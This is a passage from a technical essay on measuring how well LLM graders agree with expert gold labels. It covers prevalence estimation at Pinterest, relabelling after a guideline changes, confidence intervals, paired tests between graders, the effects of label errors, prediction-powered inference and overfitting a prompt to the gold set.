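Pinterest does use known probabilities to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily sample that favours images with many views and high risk scores from an existing safety model. A language model then labels the sampled images. The estimated prevalence is

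θ = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

where C is an image's number of views, Y is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it does not, and p is its probability of selection on each draw. Dividing by p cancels out the sample's preference for risky images. If Pinterest selects images in proportion to views multiplied by risk score, the views cancel out too, and each image counts in inverse proportion to its risk score.

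Suppose a sample contains 300 images with a risk score of 0.6, of which 90 break the policy, and 700 with a score of 0.02, of which two do. The raw share of violations is 92 in 1,000, or 9.2%. Weighting each image by the inverse of its risk score gives 90 / 0.6 + 2 / 0.02 = 250 violations out of 300 / 0.6 + 700 / 0.02 = 35,500 images, an estimated prevalence of 0.7%. The two low-risk violations contribute 100 of the 250, and one more low-risk violation among the 700 would raise the estimate to about 0.85%.

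In three policy areas, using risk scores raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. If 0.5% of images in an ordinary sample broke the policy, 2,000 labels would include about 10 violations, and a sixfold increase would bring that to about 60. A poor risk model makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Pinterest updates the risk model, it calculates prevalence with both the old and the new scores and checks that the results agree within their margins of error.

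Reweighting does not correct wrong labels. For that, Dobi and colleagues give a formula that uses the grader's recall *r* and its rate of wrongly flagging acceptable items *f*. If the grader flags a share *m* of everything, the true share of violations is

(m − f) / (r − f)

In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, the grader flagged 15.7%. Its recall was 83.3% and it wrongly flagged 14.3% of acceptable replies, so the formula gives the true figure of 2%. If the company had instead measured *f* on a gold set full of borderline replies and got 30%, the formula would put the share of violations at −27%, which is impossible. Pinterest prefers to monitor the two error rates and leave its main estimate uncorrected.

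### When the guideline changes

A new version of a guideline can make previously correct labels wrong. When Pinterest's experts relabel the gold set under a new policy, the company keeps the old labels too. Comparing the two sets shows the effect of the policy change before any moderator or model applies it.

Suppose the experts who wrote the clause on flattery replace it with a rule that only requires praise to come after any flaw that could make the plan fail. They then relabel the 200 replies.

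| | New label: violation | New label: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Old label: violation | 58 | 2 |
| Old label: acceptable | 18 | 122 |

The 18 new violations are replies that mention the missing costs only at the end, which the guideline authors wanted to prohibit. The two replies that became acceptable mention the missing costs in the first sentence but still call the plan brilliant. The guideline authors didn't intend to allow this, and they can fix the rule before a grader starts rewarding such replies.

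Some labels may also change because experts are inconsistent. The nine machine-learning experts who labelled web pages twice changed about 18% of their labels in four weeks without a new rule. A company could estimate how much of the difference comes from the rule by also having experts relabel a random part of the gold set under the old wording.

After a policy change, Pinterest scores its moderators and models only against the new labels. Tian and colleagues consider this enough to reveal whether a grader has become worse at applying the unchanged rules, since its overall score would fall. But an improvement on the changed rules can hide the decline. Suppose a grader matched the old labels on 158 of the 180 replies whose labels stayed the same and on 12 of the 20 whose labels changed, for a score of 85%. With the new guideline in its prompt, it matches the new labels on 152 of the 180 and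 on all of the 20. Its score rises to 86% even though it has become worse at cases the change shouldn't have affected. Scoring the two groups separately would reveal the decline.

Relabelling the whole set after a guideline changes can cost as much as building it. For the lung cancer notes, that would be another $47,000 each time, and the guidelines change often. But the physicians recorded each patient's full path through the decision tree, so someone could find the notes whose paths include a revised step and relabel only those. Relabelling 15 notes would cost about $5,800. For a guideline that isn't a decision tree, a written reason next to each label also lets someone find the labels a revision affects.

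Each label needs a record of which guideline version it follows. Pinterest keeps such a record and never edits a published version of the gold set. Its prevalence system also relabels some older samples under the current policy, so that a stricter rule doesn't look like a sudden increase in harmful content.

### New content and system faults

A grader's score can also fall when the guideline stays the same. Pinterest runs two separate checks to find out why.

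| Check | What Pinterest keeps the same | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Score on items added in the latest release | Policy | The grader handles new kinds of content badly |
| Score on an older version of the gold set | Policy, model, prompt and items | A software fault, a change in a component or unstable output from the model |

The check on old items reuses the same items and labels, so a significant difference in the results must come from the system. A high score is not evidence that the grader is ready for new content, because engineers may have tuned the prompt on those same items.

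The check on new items is harder to interpret, because Pinterest chooses them partly for being unlike the rest of the gold set. A grader may do badly on them even if what users post hasn't changed. The company could compare the score with scores on the new items in earlier releases, which it selected in the same way, and have human reviewers label the current ones. If the reviewers also do worse than usual, the new items are probably just harder.

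As a further safeguard, Dobi and colleagues describe having human reviewers label a random subsample of the images in each day's prevalence estimate. This check doesn't have to wait for a new gold set, and an image's chance of selection doesn't depend on how unusual it is. But when the reviewers disagree with the model, the reviewers may be wrong.

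## What a few hundred labels can show

A gold set is a sample, so a different 200 replies would have given the grader a different score. If the company drew the replies at random, it can estimate how much the score varies between samples. The usual measure is a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true figure for about 95% of samples.

In the earlier example, the grader agreed with the guideline's authors on 170 of 200 replies. The Wilson interval works well for shares like this one. If p is the observed share, n is the number of items and z is 1.96, its two ends are

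(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Measure | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 170 of 200 (85%) | 79% to 89% |
| Recall | 50 of 60 (83%) | 72% to 91% |
| Precision | 50 of 70 (71%) | 60% to 81% |
| Acceptable replies wrongly flagged | 20 of 140 (14%) | 9% to 21% |

The agreement figure has a fairly narrow interval, but recall is estimated from only 60 violations. The grader might miss as few as one violation in ten or more than one in four, and that difference would matter a lot in training. These intervals also apply only to replies drawn in the same way as the gold set, so the precision figure would not hold in everyday use, where violations are rarer.

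Many reports use a simpler interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem justifies for large samples but not always for small ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely.

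The choice of formula hardly matters for the agreement figure, since the simple formula gives a similar range, 80% to 90%. It matters much more when a sample is small or a score is near 100%. Suppose 200 random replies include four violations and the grader catches all four. The simple formula gives an interval for recall of 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 100%.

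### Rare violations, small groups and related replies

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many labels. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, a company would need about 213 violations if recall is near 83%. Finding that many would take about 710 replies if 30% were violations, but more than 10,000 random replies if only 2% were. This is why companies oversample likely violations and reweight the results.

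Breaking a score down by topic causes a similar problem. If 20 of the 200 replies concern health and the grader is right on 17, the interval for that topic is 64% to 95%. With ten topics of 20 replies each, there is about an even chance that at least one topic will score 70% or lower, even if the grader's true accuracy is 85% on every topic. A company that sees a bad score on one topic should label more replies on it before rewriting the prompt.

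Related replies also carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with school arithmetic problems built from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small language model on them. When each problem came from a different template, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When ten templates supplied ten problems each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals were no wider and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

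A formula from survey research, the design effect, estimates the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on two items from the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items. Suppose the 200 replies were five replies to each of 40 user messages, and ρ was 0.3. The design effect would be 2.2, so the set would be equivalent to about 91 independent replies, and the interval for agreement would widen to between 76% and 91%. The benchmark of research reports described earlier took about 308 pairs from each of 12 reports. Even if ρ were 0.05, its 3,695 pairs would be equivalent to about 226 independent ones.

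The correlation ρ varies greatly between kinds of source. In Qiu's data it was about 0.74 for problems from the same template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. A gold set with few sources gives a poor estimate of its own ρ, so Qiu estimated ρ from other results and widened the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect. On the arithmetic problems, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. A company could likewise estimate ρ from an older grader's results on an earlier gold set.

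Small samples also make it hard to show that a model grader is as good as an expert. In the study of medical conclusions by Jung and colleagues, two doctors judged whether a review supported each fact, and they agreed on 69% of the facts. The model grader agreed with one doctor on 71% and with the other on 68%. With only 123 facts, the 95% interval for the doctors' agreement is 60% to 77%, and it is probably wider because the facts came from only 13 conclusions. The grader could therefore be noticeably better or worse than a second doctor, even though these figures are similar.

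### Two graders on the same 300 replies

Comparing two graders takes fewer labels if both grade the same replies. Suppose the authors label 300 replies. Grader A is right on 261 (87%) and grader B on 249 (83%).

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 240 | 21 |
| A wrong | 9 | 30 |

The difference between A and B could be more than luck even though their separate intervals overlap (83% to 90% for A and 78% to 87% for B). Only the 30 replies on which exactly one grader was right help show which is better, because on the other replies both were right or both were wrong.

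McNemar's test uses only those 30 replies. If the graders were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be right on any of them. The test uses the same statistic as the earlier check for drift in experts' labels, (b − c)² / (b + c), but b is now the number of replies that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is again 3.84. A split of 21 to 9 gives 4.8, which is significant, while 20 to 10 gives 3.3, which is not. With 30 such replies, the smallest significant gap in accuracy is therefore four percentage points.

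In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends a "mid-p" version of the test for sets of 15 to 100 items. This version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and counts only half the probability of the split that occurred. The conclusions here would be the same.

A significant result still leaves the size of the gap uncertain. A simple 95% interval for A's lead runs from about half a point to seven and a half points. Significant gaps measured on small sets also tend to be too large. If A's true lead were two points, the company would usually find no significant difference, and any significant lead it measured for A would be at least about twice the true one.

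Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. If A really is four points better and exactly one grader is right on 10% of replies, a test on 300 replies will detect the difference only a little more than half the time. To find how many replies a company needs for 80% power, let g be the true gap and d the share of replies on which exactly one grader is right. Then

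n ≈ (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

With g at 0.04 and d at 0.10, n is about 490.

| True gap | Exactly one right on 5% of replies | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 4 points | 240 | 490 | 980 |
| 8 points | Impossible | 120 | 240 |

Two versions of one prompt usually give the same verdict on most replies, so a gap of a given size is easier to detect between them than between unrelated graders. But small edits tend to produce small gaps. A few hundred labels can show that one grader is much better than another, but usually not that an edit gained one or two points.

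### Wrong gold labels

Confidence intervals cover the luck of which replies entered the sample, but not mistakes in the labels. Suppose a grader is right on 95% of replies, the gold labels are right on 90%, and their errors are independent. With only two possible labels, the grader matches the gold label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

If 10% of the gold labels are wrong, a perfect grader would score 90%, and a grader that is right 95% of the time would score about 86%. Labelling 10,000 replies at the same error rate would only produce a narrow interval around 86% that excludes the true figure of 95%.

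Independent errors in the labels also make graders look more alike. A grader that is right on 91% of replies would score 82.8% against these labels, and its true four-point gap behind the better grader would appear as 3.2 points. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 760 replies instead of 490.

If the company knows how often the gold labels are right, it can undo the distortion. Let a be the grader's true accuracy, q the accuracy of the gold labels and s the grader's score. Then s = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q), and so

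a = (s + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

In the example, (0.86 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 gives back 95%. The company could estimate q by having authors carefully recheck a random sample of the gold labels. The correction fails if the grader and the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

Shared errors can make a bad grader look excellent. If a grader is right on 85% of replies and repeats all of the experts' mistakes, it agrees with them on that 85% and on the 10% they both get wrong. Its score is then 95%, which is ten points above its true accuracy and well above the 86% of the better grader with independent errors.

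In an earlier example, the worse of two graders ranked first because it shared errors with crowd raters. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the worse grader always ranks first on yes-or-no items when every grader is right wherever the reference is right. Suppose the gold labels are wrong on 10 of 100 replies, and graders A and B are both right on the other 90. If A is also right on six of the ten and B on two, then A is right on 96 replies but matches the gold labels on 94, while B is right on 92 but matches them on 98. Real graders rarely fit this pattern exactly, but the risk of ranking the worse one first grows as models become more accurate than the people who check them.

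Labelling errors matter most when violations are rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes how a model grader's mistakes distort the shares it measures, the problem that Pinterest's correction formula addresses. Experts' mistakes have the same effect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are violations, and the experts find 18 of them but also wrongly mark 2% of the acceptable replies, about 20 more. Their labels are right on almost 98% of replies, but they report 38 violations, nearly twice the true number. A perfect grader would flag only the 20 real violations, which include 18 of the experts' 38, so its measured recall would be 47%. A company with few violations in its gold set should therefore have a second expert check all of them, along with a random sample of the acceptable replies.

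Label errors had a large effect on scores in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that earlier vision models failed to recognise. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 32.4% of the labels in the part taken from the ImageNet dataset were wrong, judged against corrected labels. The correction raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of the errors originally counted against the five most accurate models were on images with wrong or questionable labels. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.95.

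The benchmark's developers had made labelling errors more likely by choosing images on which models failed. A model that correctly identifies a mislabelled image is marked wrong, so the image becomes eligible for the benchmark. A company would have the same problem if it filled its gold set with replies on which earlier graders had contradicted the experts. Those replies are worth studying, but a guideline author should confirm their labels first.

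### More replies or more experts per reply

A company that can afford 600 expert labels could have one expert label each of 600 replies or three experts label each of 200. Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time, the experts make errors independently of one another and of the graders, and the majority label becomes the gold label.

| | 600 replies, one expert each | 200 replies, three experts each |
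|---|---|---|
| Gold labels that are right | 90% | 97% |
| Expected score of a grader that is right 95% of the time | 86% | 92% |
| Power to detect a four-point gap between two graders | 70% | 39% |

(The last row assumes that exactly one grader is right on 10% of replies.)

Having three experts label each reply gives a better estimate of a grader's accuracy, because it removes most of the labelling errors. One expert per reply is better for choosing between two graders, because the same number of labels then covers more replies, which more than makes up for the noisier labels. The advantage of three experts would be smaller if they tended to make the same mistakes, as Pinterest's reviewers did.

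Others have reached similar results for comparisons. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with half as many documents and two ratings per document.

Korn and Welty (2026) argue in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often not enough, and that more than ten may be needed. They too favour more items if the company wants to know how often a model matches the majority label, but more raters if it wants to reproduce the whole range of opinion, such as a 60–40 split over whether a comment is toxic.

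The evidence comes from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which were based on datasets with several labels per item. For each simulated item, the researchers drew a probability for every possible label. Simulated raters and model A gave labels according to those probabilities, while model B used a distorted version of them. They then checked which mix of items and raters best revealed that A was closer to the raters.

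When models were scored by how often they matched the majority label, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five real label sets. The exception had 12 possible labels. When models were scored by how closely they reproduced the spread of labels, the best number of raters per item was between 40 and 240. For comments rated for toxicity, 1,000 labels were enough with 120 raters per comment. That is only about eight comments, which would be far too few to find the clauses a grader misreads.

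Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the recommendations on newly collected data. Their simulation also treated each label as independent, whereas a real rater brings the same habits to every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took those habits into account and found that reliable comparisons needed larger budgets. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one comparison and from 9 to 20 in another.

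When a guideline's authors have the right to interpret it, it is usually better to label more items than to collect more labels per item, since the target is their reading and not the spread of public opinion. The company still needs two or more independent labels on some replies, or it will not know how often its experts are wrong. It could give one label to most replies and a second label to a random 50 or 100. Extra labels are also worth collecting for indeterminate items, where the number of experts on each side is useful information.

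### Correcting many cheap labels with a few expert ones

Besides checking the grader, a company may want to know how often its assistant breaks the guideline. The grader can judge 10,000 replies cheaply but makes mistakes, while the experts can label only 200. Prediction-powered inference uses the experts' labels to estimate the grader's bias, then subtracts it from the violation rate the grader found.

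Let g be the grader's label and e the experts' label, each 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the experts label n randomly chosen replies and only the grader labels the other N, the estimated share of violations is

θ = (1/N) Σ g + (1/n) Σ (e − g)

where the first sum runs over the N replies and the second over the n. Suppose the grader flags 15% of the 9,800 replies the experts don't see, and the other 200 come out as follows:

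| | Grader: violation | Grader: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: violation | 21 | 3 |
| Experts: no violation | 11 | 165 |

On these 200 replies, the grader flags 16% and the experts flag 12%, so the grader's rate is four percentage points too high. Subtracting those four points from 15% gives an estimate of 11%.

The combined estimate is more precise than the experts' 12% alone because the experts' labels are now used only to estimate the grader's error, which varies less from reply to reply than the labels do. But if the grader and the experts had differed on 30 of the 200 replies instead of 14, the combined estimate would have been less precise than the experts' 12%. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a weight that prevents this by reducing the grader's influence when its labels predict the experts' labels poorly. With the actual 14 differences, the best weight is about 0.63, which puts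 the estimate 63% of the way from the experts' figure to the combined one.

| Method | Estimated violations | Margin of error | Expert labels needed for the same precision without the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 12.0% | ±4.5 points | 200 |
| Grader with full correction | 11.0% | ±3.7 points | About 300 |
| Grader with the best weight | 11.4% | ±3.2 points | About 410 |

The gain from the best weight depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the experts'. If n replies out of a total of T have expert labels, they are worth

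n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/T))

expert labels. In the example ρ² is 0.52. From simulations, Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4, which makes each expert label worth about one and a half. Below 0.2, the grader adds too little to be worth using. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert labels for each system under comparison, with 15 as an absolute minimum.

The correction can reveal effects that a grader misses even when it agrees well with humans overall. In an example with simulated data, Arawjo describes a student who tells a writing-feedback tool to use plainer language. A model grader gives a score out of 25 to 60 pieces of feedback from each version, and the scores show no real difference because the grader favours long answers and the plainer ones are shorter. Human scores for 15 items per version agree closely with the grader's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, so the grader seems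 trustworthy. But the student can correct the estimate without knowing that length is the cause, and the corrected estimate puts the plainer version 1.43 points ahead, close to the 1.5-point improvement built into the data.

For the method to work, the expert-labelled replies must be a random sample, or the company must know each reply's chance of selection and reweight accordingly. The experts' labels must also be right, because the method corrects the grader towards those labels even when they are wrong.

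### The limit on what a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. More precisely, if the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is correct, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The formula above then gives at most 2n, however many grader labels the company adds.

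For example, suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies, of which 900 comply with the guideline and 100 violate it, and the grader agrees with the experts on 900 of the 1,000. If the grader finds all 100 violations, its 100 mistakes must all be acceptable replies that it flagged, so only half of its flags are right. If it finds only 60 violations, it misses 40 and wrongly flags 60 acceptable replies, so again half of its flags are right. Even if it finds all 100, ρ² is 0.44 and each expert label is worth at most 1.8.

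The theorem assumes that each reply is either right or wrong, that the experts label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased, or correct on average over many samples. It also assumes that the method uses only the labels, not the content of the replies. Letting the grader give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels helps in practice, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference in that case.

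In their experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain from yes-or-no labels stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. The limit depends on how the grader compares with the assistant it grades, and both are far better today.

In the example with 200 expert labels, the limit did not apply because the grader agreed with the experts on 93% of replies, which was higher than the assistant's compliance rate of 88%. The limit would apply if a newer assistant complied in 98% of replies and the grader's agreement stayed at 93%. A grader therefore saves fewer expert labels as the assistant improves, unless the grader improves too.

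Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. Checking whether a reply mentions that a business plan lacks a cost estimate may be easier than noticing the omission, especially if the grader's prompt includes it. Even halving the number of expert labels can be valuable when each label costs about $390, as with the lung cancer notes.

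### Tuning a prompt on the gold set

These calculations assume that nobody has adjusted the grader to fit the gold labels. Suppose engineers try 20 prompts on the same 200 replies. Every prompt has a true accuracy of 85%, and any two give different verdicts on 10% of replies. The highest score will still be about 88% on average, which overstates the prompt's accuracy by three points, because the engineers pick the prompt that was luckiest on those replies.

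People also often pick the wrong prompt when they compare prompts on a small set. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages, using their results on 120 messages as the truth. In 43% of random sets of 20 messages, the highest-scoring prompt was not the best one.

Repeatedly editing a prompt to fix particular mistakes, as Pinterest's engineers do, can inflate the score further. Revising the guideline has the same effect, so the final agreement in OpenAI's 2023 loop is a poor estimate of agreement on new examples.

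*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), a study of bias in language models, used an automatic labeller to decide whether answers were unfair. The researchers had adjusted the tool on the same answers they used to measure its agreement with people, and in their notes they described the resulting figure as optimistic. They then had a person label a fresh sample of 120 answers without seeing the tool's labels. The tool matched the person on 104 of them, or 87% (95% interval 79% to 92%).

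The usual protection against overfitting is to divide the gold set before tuning starts. Engineers can look at one part as often as they like and use the held-out part only to score the finished grader. Arawjo warns that even informal changes, such as glancing at disagreements and adjusting the prompt, count as tuning. Tuning on the expert-labelled replies also undermines prediction-powered inference, because the grader then makes fewer mistakes on them than on other replies, so the correction will be too small.

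Related replies should stay in the same part, for the same reason as Google's pairs of similar ads. Qiu at first divided arithmetic templates separately at each level of difficulty, so most of the original questions behind the tuning templates also appeared in the held-out part, in an easier or harder version. Qiu then divided the set by original question instead, though in that case the main results hardly changed.

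Holding replies back makes the final score less precise. If the company keeps 100 of its 200 replies for the final test and the grader is right on 85, the interval is 77% to 91%. The held-out score is still the one to report, even if the grader scores 93% on the other 100 replies, because averaging the two would bring back part of the inflation. An eight-point difference between two sets of 100 could be luck, so it doesn't prove that the engineers overfitted the prompt.

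A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the engineers edit the prompt after a disappointing final score, their next result on the same replies is no longer an independent test, even if they never read the replies. The company can slow this down by telling the engineers only whether the grader reached the required score. After several attempts, it should move those replies to the tuning part and have the experts label new ones.
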